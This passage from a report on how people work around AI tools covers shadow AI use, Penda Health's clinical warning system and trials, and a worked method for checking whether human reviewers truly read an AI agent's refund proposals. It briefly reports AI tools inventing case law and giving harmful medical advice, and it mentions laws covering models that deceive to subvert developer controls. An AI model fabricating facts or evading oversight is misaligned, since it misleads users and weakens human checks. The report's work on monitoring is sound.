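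Training may not prevent complacent or inappropriate use. Employees with AI training were more likely to report such use than those without it (63% compared with 46%), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for frequency of use. Trained employees were also more likely to examine AI output critically. Training may make people more confident as well as more careful, or trained employees may recognise more of their own behaviour as inappropriate.

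Sometimes the approved tool can't do the job, as with the university employee mentioned earlier, who wrote a program to shrink spending data until Microsoft Copilot could read it. Lee and colleagues report that dealing with managers and bureaucracy took more effort than the programming. A manager had suggested connecting an earlier project to a centrally managed system. The employee declined, thinking this would bury the work in bureaucracy, and the manager later publicly questioned the employee's job title. A senior leader required the project to cost nothing and go through central approval. At one point bureaucracy blocked progress for months, until a senior academic intervened. The employee eventually pursued the project with academics from other faculties and a research centre.

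This account relies on the employee's own notes, memories and emails, and doesn't include the manager's reply. The manager may have had a good reason to object to a colleague building a private system around staff spending data. The account can't establish who was right, but it gives the sequence of events in more detail than a survey could. It also suggests asking other employees who have built something in private whether the official tool was inadequate or whether getting permission was harder than writing the program.

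The risks depend on the kind of workaround. If an employee uses a public chatbot for convenience, confidential information may leave the company. If an employee builds a private fix for an official tool, the data may stay inside, but other people come to depend on a program that nobody else knows how to repair.

### Can minor design errors cause workplace incidents?

Some tools fit the work badly from the start because their designers misjudged what workers needed. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues tried to measure how often this leads to harm. They matched 214 of the 286 workplace incidents they had collected to specific job tasks, such as gathering legal research. They also asked 202 workers and 197 engineers which traits an AI system should have for such tasks, using 12 pairs of opposites like imaginative versus practical and fast versus explainable.

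A language model then read the news reports and answered two questions about each task. Did the AI show the opposite of the trait workers wanted? If so, would the incident still have happened without that mismatch? By this test, mismatched traits contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%.

In legal work, the typical problem was that lawyers wanted a practical system but got an imaginative one. A South African legal team found that its AI tool had invented case law in an urgent court filing. In human resources, workers wanted explainable systems and got fast ones. Amazon used an automated system to decide which delivery drivers to fire. The system relied mainly on punctuality and penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic and bad weather.

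The 84% figure is less informative than it looks. The most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, and almost any wrong answer could count as not precise enough. A tool that invents court cases has failed by anyone's standard, so it's odd to call this a minor design error. Two researchers checked a sample of the model's judgments and mostly agreed with them, but this only shows that people read the news stories the same way, not that a different design would have prevented the incidents. The analysis also leaves out workplace incidents that didn't match any task in the survey, and covers 179 of the original 286 incidents (63%).

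De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to the people who build AI, because the engineers in the survey preferred a trait that workers didn't want. Those engineers may not have worked on any of the systems in the incidents. Still, asking workers and engineers the same questions is an easy way to find a disagreement before a company releases a product.

The incidents also leave out people who cope with a tool that doesn't suit their work, such as a lawyer who checks every citation and deletes the invented ones.

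### How did clinicians in Kenya respond to AI warnings?

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, looked for this kind of hidden mismatch while introducing an AI tool. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the clinicians' notes during each visit. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice the clinician could ignore. A red warning opened a pop-up the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still made the decision.

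*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, in which Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The authors work at Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, and OpenAI funded the research.

For the other clinicians, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording the warnings it would have given without showing them. Penda could therefore compare how often visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first, this rate was 35% to 40% in both groups and hardly lower for clinicians who could see the warnings, even though Penda's review found the warnings generally good.

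The rate alone didn't explain why clinicians hadn't acted on a warning. They might have missed it, clicked past it, or read it and disagreed. Penda's staff followed clinicians at every clinic as they worked and collected feedback through surveys and group discussions. They had already fixed some problems during testing, but others appeared only in real clinics.

| Obstacle | What happened | Penda's response |
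| --- | --- | --- |
| The first design checked a visit only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy | Clinicians had already explained the next steps and found it awkward to reverse them | Run the check whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record |
| No signal when the AI had no concerns | Clinicians waited in case a warning was coming | Add the green tick |
| Many simultaneous requests slowed the tool | Warnings arrived too late to be useful | Rewrite the code, so that an average response took less than three seconds |
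| Some clinicians wrote their notes later | A patient could collect medicines before the AI had checked the prescription | Coach clinicians to write notes during the visit |

The last two problems came to light only when clinicians were seeing real patients. Penda solved one by changing the software and the other by asking clinicians to change how they worked.

Penda also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to encourage use of the tool, and showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with those of their peers. By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Penda made several of these changes at around the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the faster software, the coaching or the peer comparisons. Clinicians with the highest rates improved at first but got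 worse again towards the end.

Incident reports would have been a poor substitute. Staff filed only 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them in the group with the tool. Even at the final rate of 20%, clinicians in that group would have left about 4,100 of their 20,589 visits in red.

One of the seven reports concerned an infant who died after a visit early in the rollout. The AI had repeatedly recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Penda couldn't determine whether the clinician saw those warnings, because red alerts weren't yet reliably visible and the company wasn't yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them. Investigating that report could have exposed the display problem, but only after the infant had died.

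Incident counts also leave out times the tool helped. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her notice a possible heart defect in an infant. She said she would have missed it on any other day and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

### Should clinicians have followed the warnings?

A lower left-in-red rate is an improvement only if the warnings are right and acting on them helps patients. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. During the first month, when the warnings had little effect on what clinicians did, the reductions were 6% and 4% and could have been due to chance.

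But the physicians could judge only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be better documentation. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a stronger test, a randomised trial that began four days after the rollout ended (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the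 tool as without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Notes improved again, but the result for treatment failure is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 72% of cases.

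The left-in-red rate makes clinicians' response to warnings look better than it was. A clinician who follows half of a warning may turn the light from red to yellow, which lowers the rate, without doing everything the patient needs. An incident count would have shown no problem with the tool, because reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to it.

Following every warning wouldn't be safe either. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda used an earlier version that clinicians had to click a button to consult. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the AI made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians fully or partly adopted 59% of them. The most common harmful recommendation was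 an inappropriate medicine. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result.

Penda's early audit of that version had found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases it could assess. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about one in 3,000 (0.922^99), so luck probably doesn't explain the result. The two groups of reviewers may have used different standards, or the tool may have changed between the reviews. Either way, a company that checks its tool only against its own standards could miss a lot of harmful advice.

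Clinicians were probably right to leave some warnings unresolved. One complained that the tool flagged injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Ranking clinicians by how many red warnings they clear could push them to give such a patient tablets. A better measure would count how often clinicians follow good warnings and reject bad ones. It would cost more, because experts would have to review a sample of warnings to judge which were good.

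Clinicians often override conventional software too. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reports that they override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts in electronic ordering systems. It also cites research on intensive-care clinicians who received AI advice about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sometimes ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it alongside other evidence, or adapted it, for instance by accepting only part.

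### Earlier adaptations in Thailand and North Carolina

Nurses were adapting to clinical AI before chatbots became popular. Google tested a system in Thai clinics to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses were supposed to photograph patients' eyes and get a result within minutes, instead of waiting weeks for a specialist. Emma Beede and other Google researchers visited the clinics and reported in 2020 that the system rejected about a fifth of the images, often because the rooms weren't dark enough. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some advised patients against taking part in the study because a referral could mean a long trip to a hospital. These problems wouldn't have appeared in a count of incidents, because the system was designed to reject poor images for safety.

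At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, Sepsis Watch predicted which emergency patients were likely to develop sepsis. Specialist nurses were supposed to monitor the predictions and phone the doctor about patients at high risk. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins reported in 2020 that the nurses also looked through the patient's record before calling, chose a good moment, and found tactful ways to raise a computer's prediction with a busy doctor. Elish and Watkins called this "repair work", and when it succeeded, it would not appear in a count of incidents.

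### What if nobody planned the use?

In all these cases, somebody had decided how people should use the tool, which isn't true of many uses of a general-purpose assistant. A person who chats with one because they are lonely, or asks it whether to leave their partner, isn't getting past an obstacle in the product. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's definition requires that something block the user from reaching a goal the system was designed to serve, so "workaround" is probably the wrong word for these uses.

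Users may also be working around an obstacle outside the AI product. Someone who confides in an assistant because the wait for a therapist is six months is working around the health service, and the AI company can't shorten that wait. Another person may have plenty of people to talk to and still prefer the assistant. The two conversations could look identical in the company's records.

The same uncertainty appears at work. About half of the employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues said they at least sometimes used AI to get work done instead of involving other people. Few offices have a procedure for whom to ask about a difficult email, so there is usually no work-as-imagined to compare this with. Nearly one in five employees in organisations that used AI said it had reduced communication or collaboration, but about two in five said it had increased them.

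Incident counts are especially poor at detecting gradual harm from uses such as companionship and personal advice. Excessive politeness almost never contributed to the workplace incidents that De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues studied. But they caution that such failures take time to surface and may not be newsworthy, and that overly agreeable AI has caused severe harm in mental health. To study these uses, researchers could ask people what they hope to get from the assistant, then ask months later whether they got it and what else in their lives has changed.

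## How could a company monitor workarounds in its AI systems?

Engineers use the term "safety case" for a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Part of the argument usually concerns what people will do, such as reading every command that deletes data. If they stop, the argument no longer holds, even if the AI hasn't changed and nothing has gone wrong yet. A company can look for workarounds by checking assumptions like this one:

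1. Write down what the safety case assumes users do.
2. Choose a signal for each assumption, meaning something observable that would probably change if the assumption were false.
3. Examine a random sample of ordinary sessions, as well as sessions that complaints or automated checks have flagged.
4. Ask users why they did what they did.
5. Judge the risk, for instance by asking which safeguard the practice removes and whether anyone could reverse the harm.
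6. Change the design, the rules or the workload, or decide to leave the practice alone.
7. Measure the signal again, along with the harm it was supposed to warn about.

The assumptions are hard to write down because designers may not notice they are making them. Designers who assume that a person approves each refund are also assuming that the person has time to read the case, can see the relevant facts on the screen, and won't get into trouble for refusing. Making a FRAM map can help because the analyst has to ask where the time and information come from.

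The company needs to review both flagged sessions and a random sample, because flagged sessions can't show how common a practice is, and a random sample, like an audit of 50 flights, can easily miss rare practices.

| Assumption | Signal | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers read each request before approving it | Approval time | The reviewer had already read the case in another window |
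| Users act on a warning unless they have a good reason not to | Override rate | Many of the warnings are wrong |
| Users exempt only routine, low-risk actions from approval | Breadth of standing permissions | The agent is working on a disposable copy, with nothing valuable in reach |
| Users accept a refusal | Repeated rewording of the same request | The assistant misunderstood a legitimate question |
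| Work stays in the approved tool | Copying text to or from other tools | The user is pasting a finished answer into a report |
| Safety features stay on | Share of users who have disabled each feature | The feature conflicts with a screen reader or other software the user needs |

A signal can also look fine when the assumption behind it is false. A reviewer who leaves a request open while making coffee will have a long approval time even if they barely read the request. Similarly, a copied wristband still produces a perfect match.

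### Sixty fast approvals

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent that answers customers and can propose refunds. An employee must review each refund before the shop pays it. The safety case assumes that the employee compares the proposal with the customer's order and the refund policy. To check this, the shop takes a random sample of 400 approved refunds from cases where nobody complained. In 60 of them, the reviewer approved the refund in under three seconds.

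Cases without complaints are worth checking because customers who are refunded too much have little reason to complain. The shop would need a separate sample of cases with complaints to learn about customers who were refunded too little.

The share of fast approvals is 60/400, or 15%. The usual approximate 95% interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.15 ± 0.035

or 11.5% to 18.5%. If the shop approves 20,000 such refunds a month, between 2,300 and 3,700 of them probably go through in under three seconds.

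This interval is too narrow if the fast approvals come mostly from a few people. Suppose 40 reviewers each handled 10 of the sampled cases, and the correlation between two cases handled by the same reviewer is 0.3. Dividing the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7, shows that the 400 cases provide about as much information as 108 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 8% to 22%. The shop should also check how the fast approvals are distributed across reviewers, because having four reviewers who never read the cases is a different problem from having 40 who sometimes skip the reading.

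Nobody can read an order history in three seconds, but it would be premature to call the approvals unsafe. The clock starts when the approval box opens, and the shop doesn't know what the reviewer did before that. So it shows reviewers some of their own recent cases and asks them to explain what they did. Suppose they account for the 60 approvals like this:

| Reviewer's explanation | Approvals | Possible response |
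| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the case in the order system before opening the approval box | 31 | Start the clock when the reviewer opens the case |
| The refund was under $10, and the team approves those without reading | 17 | Decide whether to make this an official rule |
| Was behind on an hourly target and didn't read the case | 12 | Change the target or add reviewers |

About half of the fast approvals weren't workarounds. The workaround for small refunds may be sensible, because reading the case could cost more than the refund. It would become expensive if customers learned about it and made dozens of small claims, so the shop might set a monthly limit per customer. The remaining 12 approvals, 3% of the sample, should worry the shop most. They resulted from a target that its managers set.

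Reviewers may not remember, or may prefer the explanation that makes them look careful. The shop can check some answers against the order system, which records whether the reviewer opened the order. It also needs to know whether the refunds were correct, so it asks an experienced employee to re-check all 400 without seeing how long each approval took. Suppose she finds that 3 of the 60 fast approvals and 17 of the 340 slower ones were wrong, an error rate of 5% in both groups.

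Three errors are too few to support a firm conclusion. The true error rate for fast approvals could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so the shop would have to re-check more of them. If fast and slow approvals did have equal error rates, it might be because reviewers are good at recognising easy cases and approving them quickly. Or reading might not help reviewers catch mistakes, in which case the slow approvals are no safer than the fast ones and the safety case has a more serious problem than reviewers' speed.

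The shop could tell these apart by planting some refunds that its policy clearly forbids, with the payment blocked, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If reviewers refuse nearly all of the planted refunds, the review works. If they approve most of them, including the ones they spend a minute on, slowing the reviewers down won't help.

Suppose the shop then drops the hourly target and starts paying refunds under $10 automatically. A month later, fast approvals have fallen from 15% to 8% of reviewed refunds. Some of that fall would have happened even if nobody had become more careful, because the small refunds that reviewers used to approve quickly are no longer in the queue. A fair comparison would include only refunds of $10 or more in both months, and would count wrong refunds as well as fast approvals.

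### Tools for studying ordinary use

A shop can read 400 refund cases, but an AI developer with millions of users can't read a useful share of their conversations, and many users wouldn't want it to. Anthropic built Clio to deal with both problems. A language model summarises each conversation, the software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of individual conversations. An analyst might find that many people reword medical questions after a refusal, without learning who they are.

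*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes several limitations that Clio's creators acknowledge. The tool can't definitively establish what a user intended, and patterns from one AI system may not hold for another. Its creators also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, which matters for workarounds because a group large enough to protect everyone's identity may be too large to reveal a shortcut that only one team uses.

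Anthropic used privacy-preserving analysis to study 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read and classified each transcript, and Anthropic checked the labels against telemetry, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code. This cross-check is worth copying because it catches a model that misreads conversations.

The study also shows that this method can miss workarounds that happen outside the session. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices failed with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic says it can't observe what happens outside the session or ask these users whether they got what they wanted. A novice who gave up may have abandoned the project, asked a colleague, or pasted the problem into a competitor's product. The last two are workarounds that the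 transcript wouldn't show. The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps, and AI can now conduct them. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced an AI interviewer and reported on its interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. About two thirds said AI's main role was helping them with a task rather than doing it for them, whereas Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations showed a roughly even split. This difference is a good reason to collect both kinds of evidence, though it doesn't prove that anyone misremembered, because the two groups of people weren't the same.

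A company may not need thousands of interviews to learn why people use a workaround. When Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers about permission prompts, few new themes appeared after the twelfth interview, and the last two added none. Larger samples are more useful for estimating how common each reason is, or for reaching users in many countries and occupations. But a large sample can still be biased. A participant in one of NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The shop avoids part of this problem by choosing cases at random and approaching the reviewers who handled them.

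With better logs, a company could also answer some questions without an interview. Salerno and colleagues recommend that coding agents distinguish between a user rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. At present, the log may show the same "no" for both.

### Who can see what?

The shop in the example owns the refund process and employs the reviewers, but it probably bought the agent from another company, so each company has only part of the information.

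| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | Approvals, refusals, rewording and settings in its own product, across many customers | Users' deadlines, the other tools they use, and what happens to the work afterwards |
| Deployer | Its own staff, targets, complaints and business records | How other companies use the product, and what staff do on personal accounts |
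| Outside researcher | Published studies, public collections of conversations, and whatever volunteers describe | The total number of sessions, or a random sample of them, unless a company provides access |

In the refund example, the developer might notice that 15% of approvals took under three seconds and improve the approval box, but only the shop knows about the hourly target. If neither tells the other, the developer may spend months redesigning a screen that wasn't causing the problem.

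Sharing the raw records is often difficult. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. But the shop could tell the developer, without revealing anything about any customer, that 12 of 60 fast approvals were due to an hourly target and 31 to reading elsewhere.

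Outside researchers have the least access, but they have less to lose from an embarrassing result. A company could let them draw the random sample, re-check the classifications and publish the method. This would make the company's findings more credible, particularly if it concludes that its own product is safe.

### What do laws and guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence about ordinary use. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must monitor them after they go on the market. The act defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use" of a system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 72*). Providers must collect performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*), so one that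 only waited for complaints would struggle to comply. But the article doesn't mention workarounds or random samples, and a provider could probably comply by tracking accuracy alone.

Deployers have their own duties under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. They must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, monitor it on that basis, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also give the people who oversee it the training, authority and support they need. In Safety-II terms, the instructions are work-as-imagined. Finding a widespread workaround shows a deployer that its staff aren't following the instructions, so it has a legal reason to avoid looking closely for workarounds. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a documented search for workarounds, followed by a fix, as evidence that the deployer takes its duties seriously.

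Most of this does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). They postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and the duties of deployers, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert lists post-market monitoring as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. The practical effect of this is unclear while the rules that define a high-risk system don't yet apply.

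The European Commission originally had to adopt binding rules on the contents of monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendments instead require it to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include a section on how people actually use the system, but the Commission isn't required to add one.

Many AI systems will fall outside these rules. The earlier of the two deadlines covers AI in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A refund agent or an ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't be covered.

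American state laws concern much rarer events. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Examples in KPMG's summary (2026) include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, and unauthorised access to a model that leads to death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds that California's deadline drops to 24 hours if the danger is imminent. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's but kept the shorter deadline, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A later KPMG comparison also includes Illinois.

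From January 2027, a California agency must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about these incidents, but the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the individual reports from public records requests. These incident definitions don't cover a person approving an agent's actions without reading them, unless a disaster follows.

For NIST's report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, then listed the problems people face when they monitor deployed AI. The report imposes no duties and doesn't set out a method. A programme to monitor workarounds would face many of these problems: companies make too little use of telemetry, they know little about what users intend, and collecting feedback is a burden. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues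 suggest may mean that researchers have neglected them. Workshop participants also wanted guidance on field studies. One complained that organisations can take months to approve even a study exempt from the rules on human research.

A company that wants to study workarounds therefore has to do so mostly on its own initiative.

### How could monitoring backfire?

The shop's data on approval times could easily become a way to watch its staff. A manager who can see that one reviewer takes four seconds and another takes forty may start ranking them, although the faster one may have already read the case elsewhere. Removing names isn't always enough to protect reviewers. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity can help identify a user, and in a team of three where only one person works Sunday evenings, the timestamps alone identify that person.

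The shop can limit this by having a separate team or an outside researcher hold the individual records and conduct the interviews. Managers would receive only combined results, and none for groups below a minimum size. The shop should also tell reviewers what it records, why, and when it will delete the data. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers before introducing a high-risk AI system at work, but reviewers would reasonably also want to know if the shop records the timing of their approvals.

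Punishing reviewers would harm them and make the data less reliable. Suppose the shop disciplines the people behind the 12 unread approvals. The next month, reviewers who are behind on their target will open the box, wait ten seconds and click "approve". The fast approvals will disappear, and the shop will lose its best clue that the target is too high. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that when many employees break a computer security rule, a company can't discipline them all, and that sanctions it doesn't enforce don't deter anyone.

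The shop should set limits on its promise not to punish reviewers, and explain them before the interviews begin. The promise should protect a reviewer who admits to skipping small refunds, but not one who approves refunds for friends.

Setting a target for a measure can make it less useful, even without punishment. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to change it. If the shop paid a bonus to teams with few fast approvals, reviewers would approve cases slowly, whether or not they read them. The shop would do better to use approval time only to decide where to look, and to judge the review by results that are harder to fake, such as the share of planted refunds that reviewers refuse.

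The participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching wherever data are available. Approval times are easy to collect, but they won't show that a reviewer photographed the screen with a phone and asked a personal chatbot what to do. The interviews should therefore include open questions about how people do the work, as well as questions about the cases the signal flagged.

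The shop could require reviewers to read every case inside the approval box, which would make its timings more accurate but might make fraud harder to spot. If the order system shows a customer's earlier refunds and the box doesn't, the 31 cases that reviewers read elsewhere may have been the best reviewed. The shop should therefore try this with a few teams first and make sure it can undo the change.

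### How could a company test the programme?

Companies have already used parts of this procedure on deployed AI, as Penda Health did with its unresolved warnings and Anthropic with its permission prompts. But neither compared teams with and without a monitoring programme, so their results can't show whether the monitoring itself reduced harm.

Machine learning could also help automate the search. In *AI/ML for exploring future variability scenarios in complex sociotechnical systems*, Trierveiler, Woltjer and Sell (2025) suggest using it to detect early signs that everyday work is drifting away from the plan. Their proposal is preliminary and rests on a review of existing methods, which they had not yet applied to real data. Software that looks for changes or rare events could detect a sudden rise in fast approvals after a new target, but it would be less likely to detect a workaround that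 everyone had used since the first day.

The shop could test the full programme, including the interviews and the changes that follow, by randomly assigning half of its support teams to it while the other half carry on as before. It would then re-check a random sample of refunds from both groups. The formula used earlier for comparing two designs gives a sample of about 7,000 refunds per group to detect a fall in wrong refunds from 5% to 4%, but the shop would need more because refunds handled by the same team tend to be alike. At two minutes per refund, the re-checking would take at least 470 hours, or about three months of one person's time.
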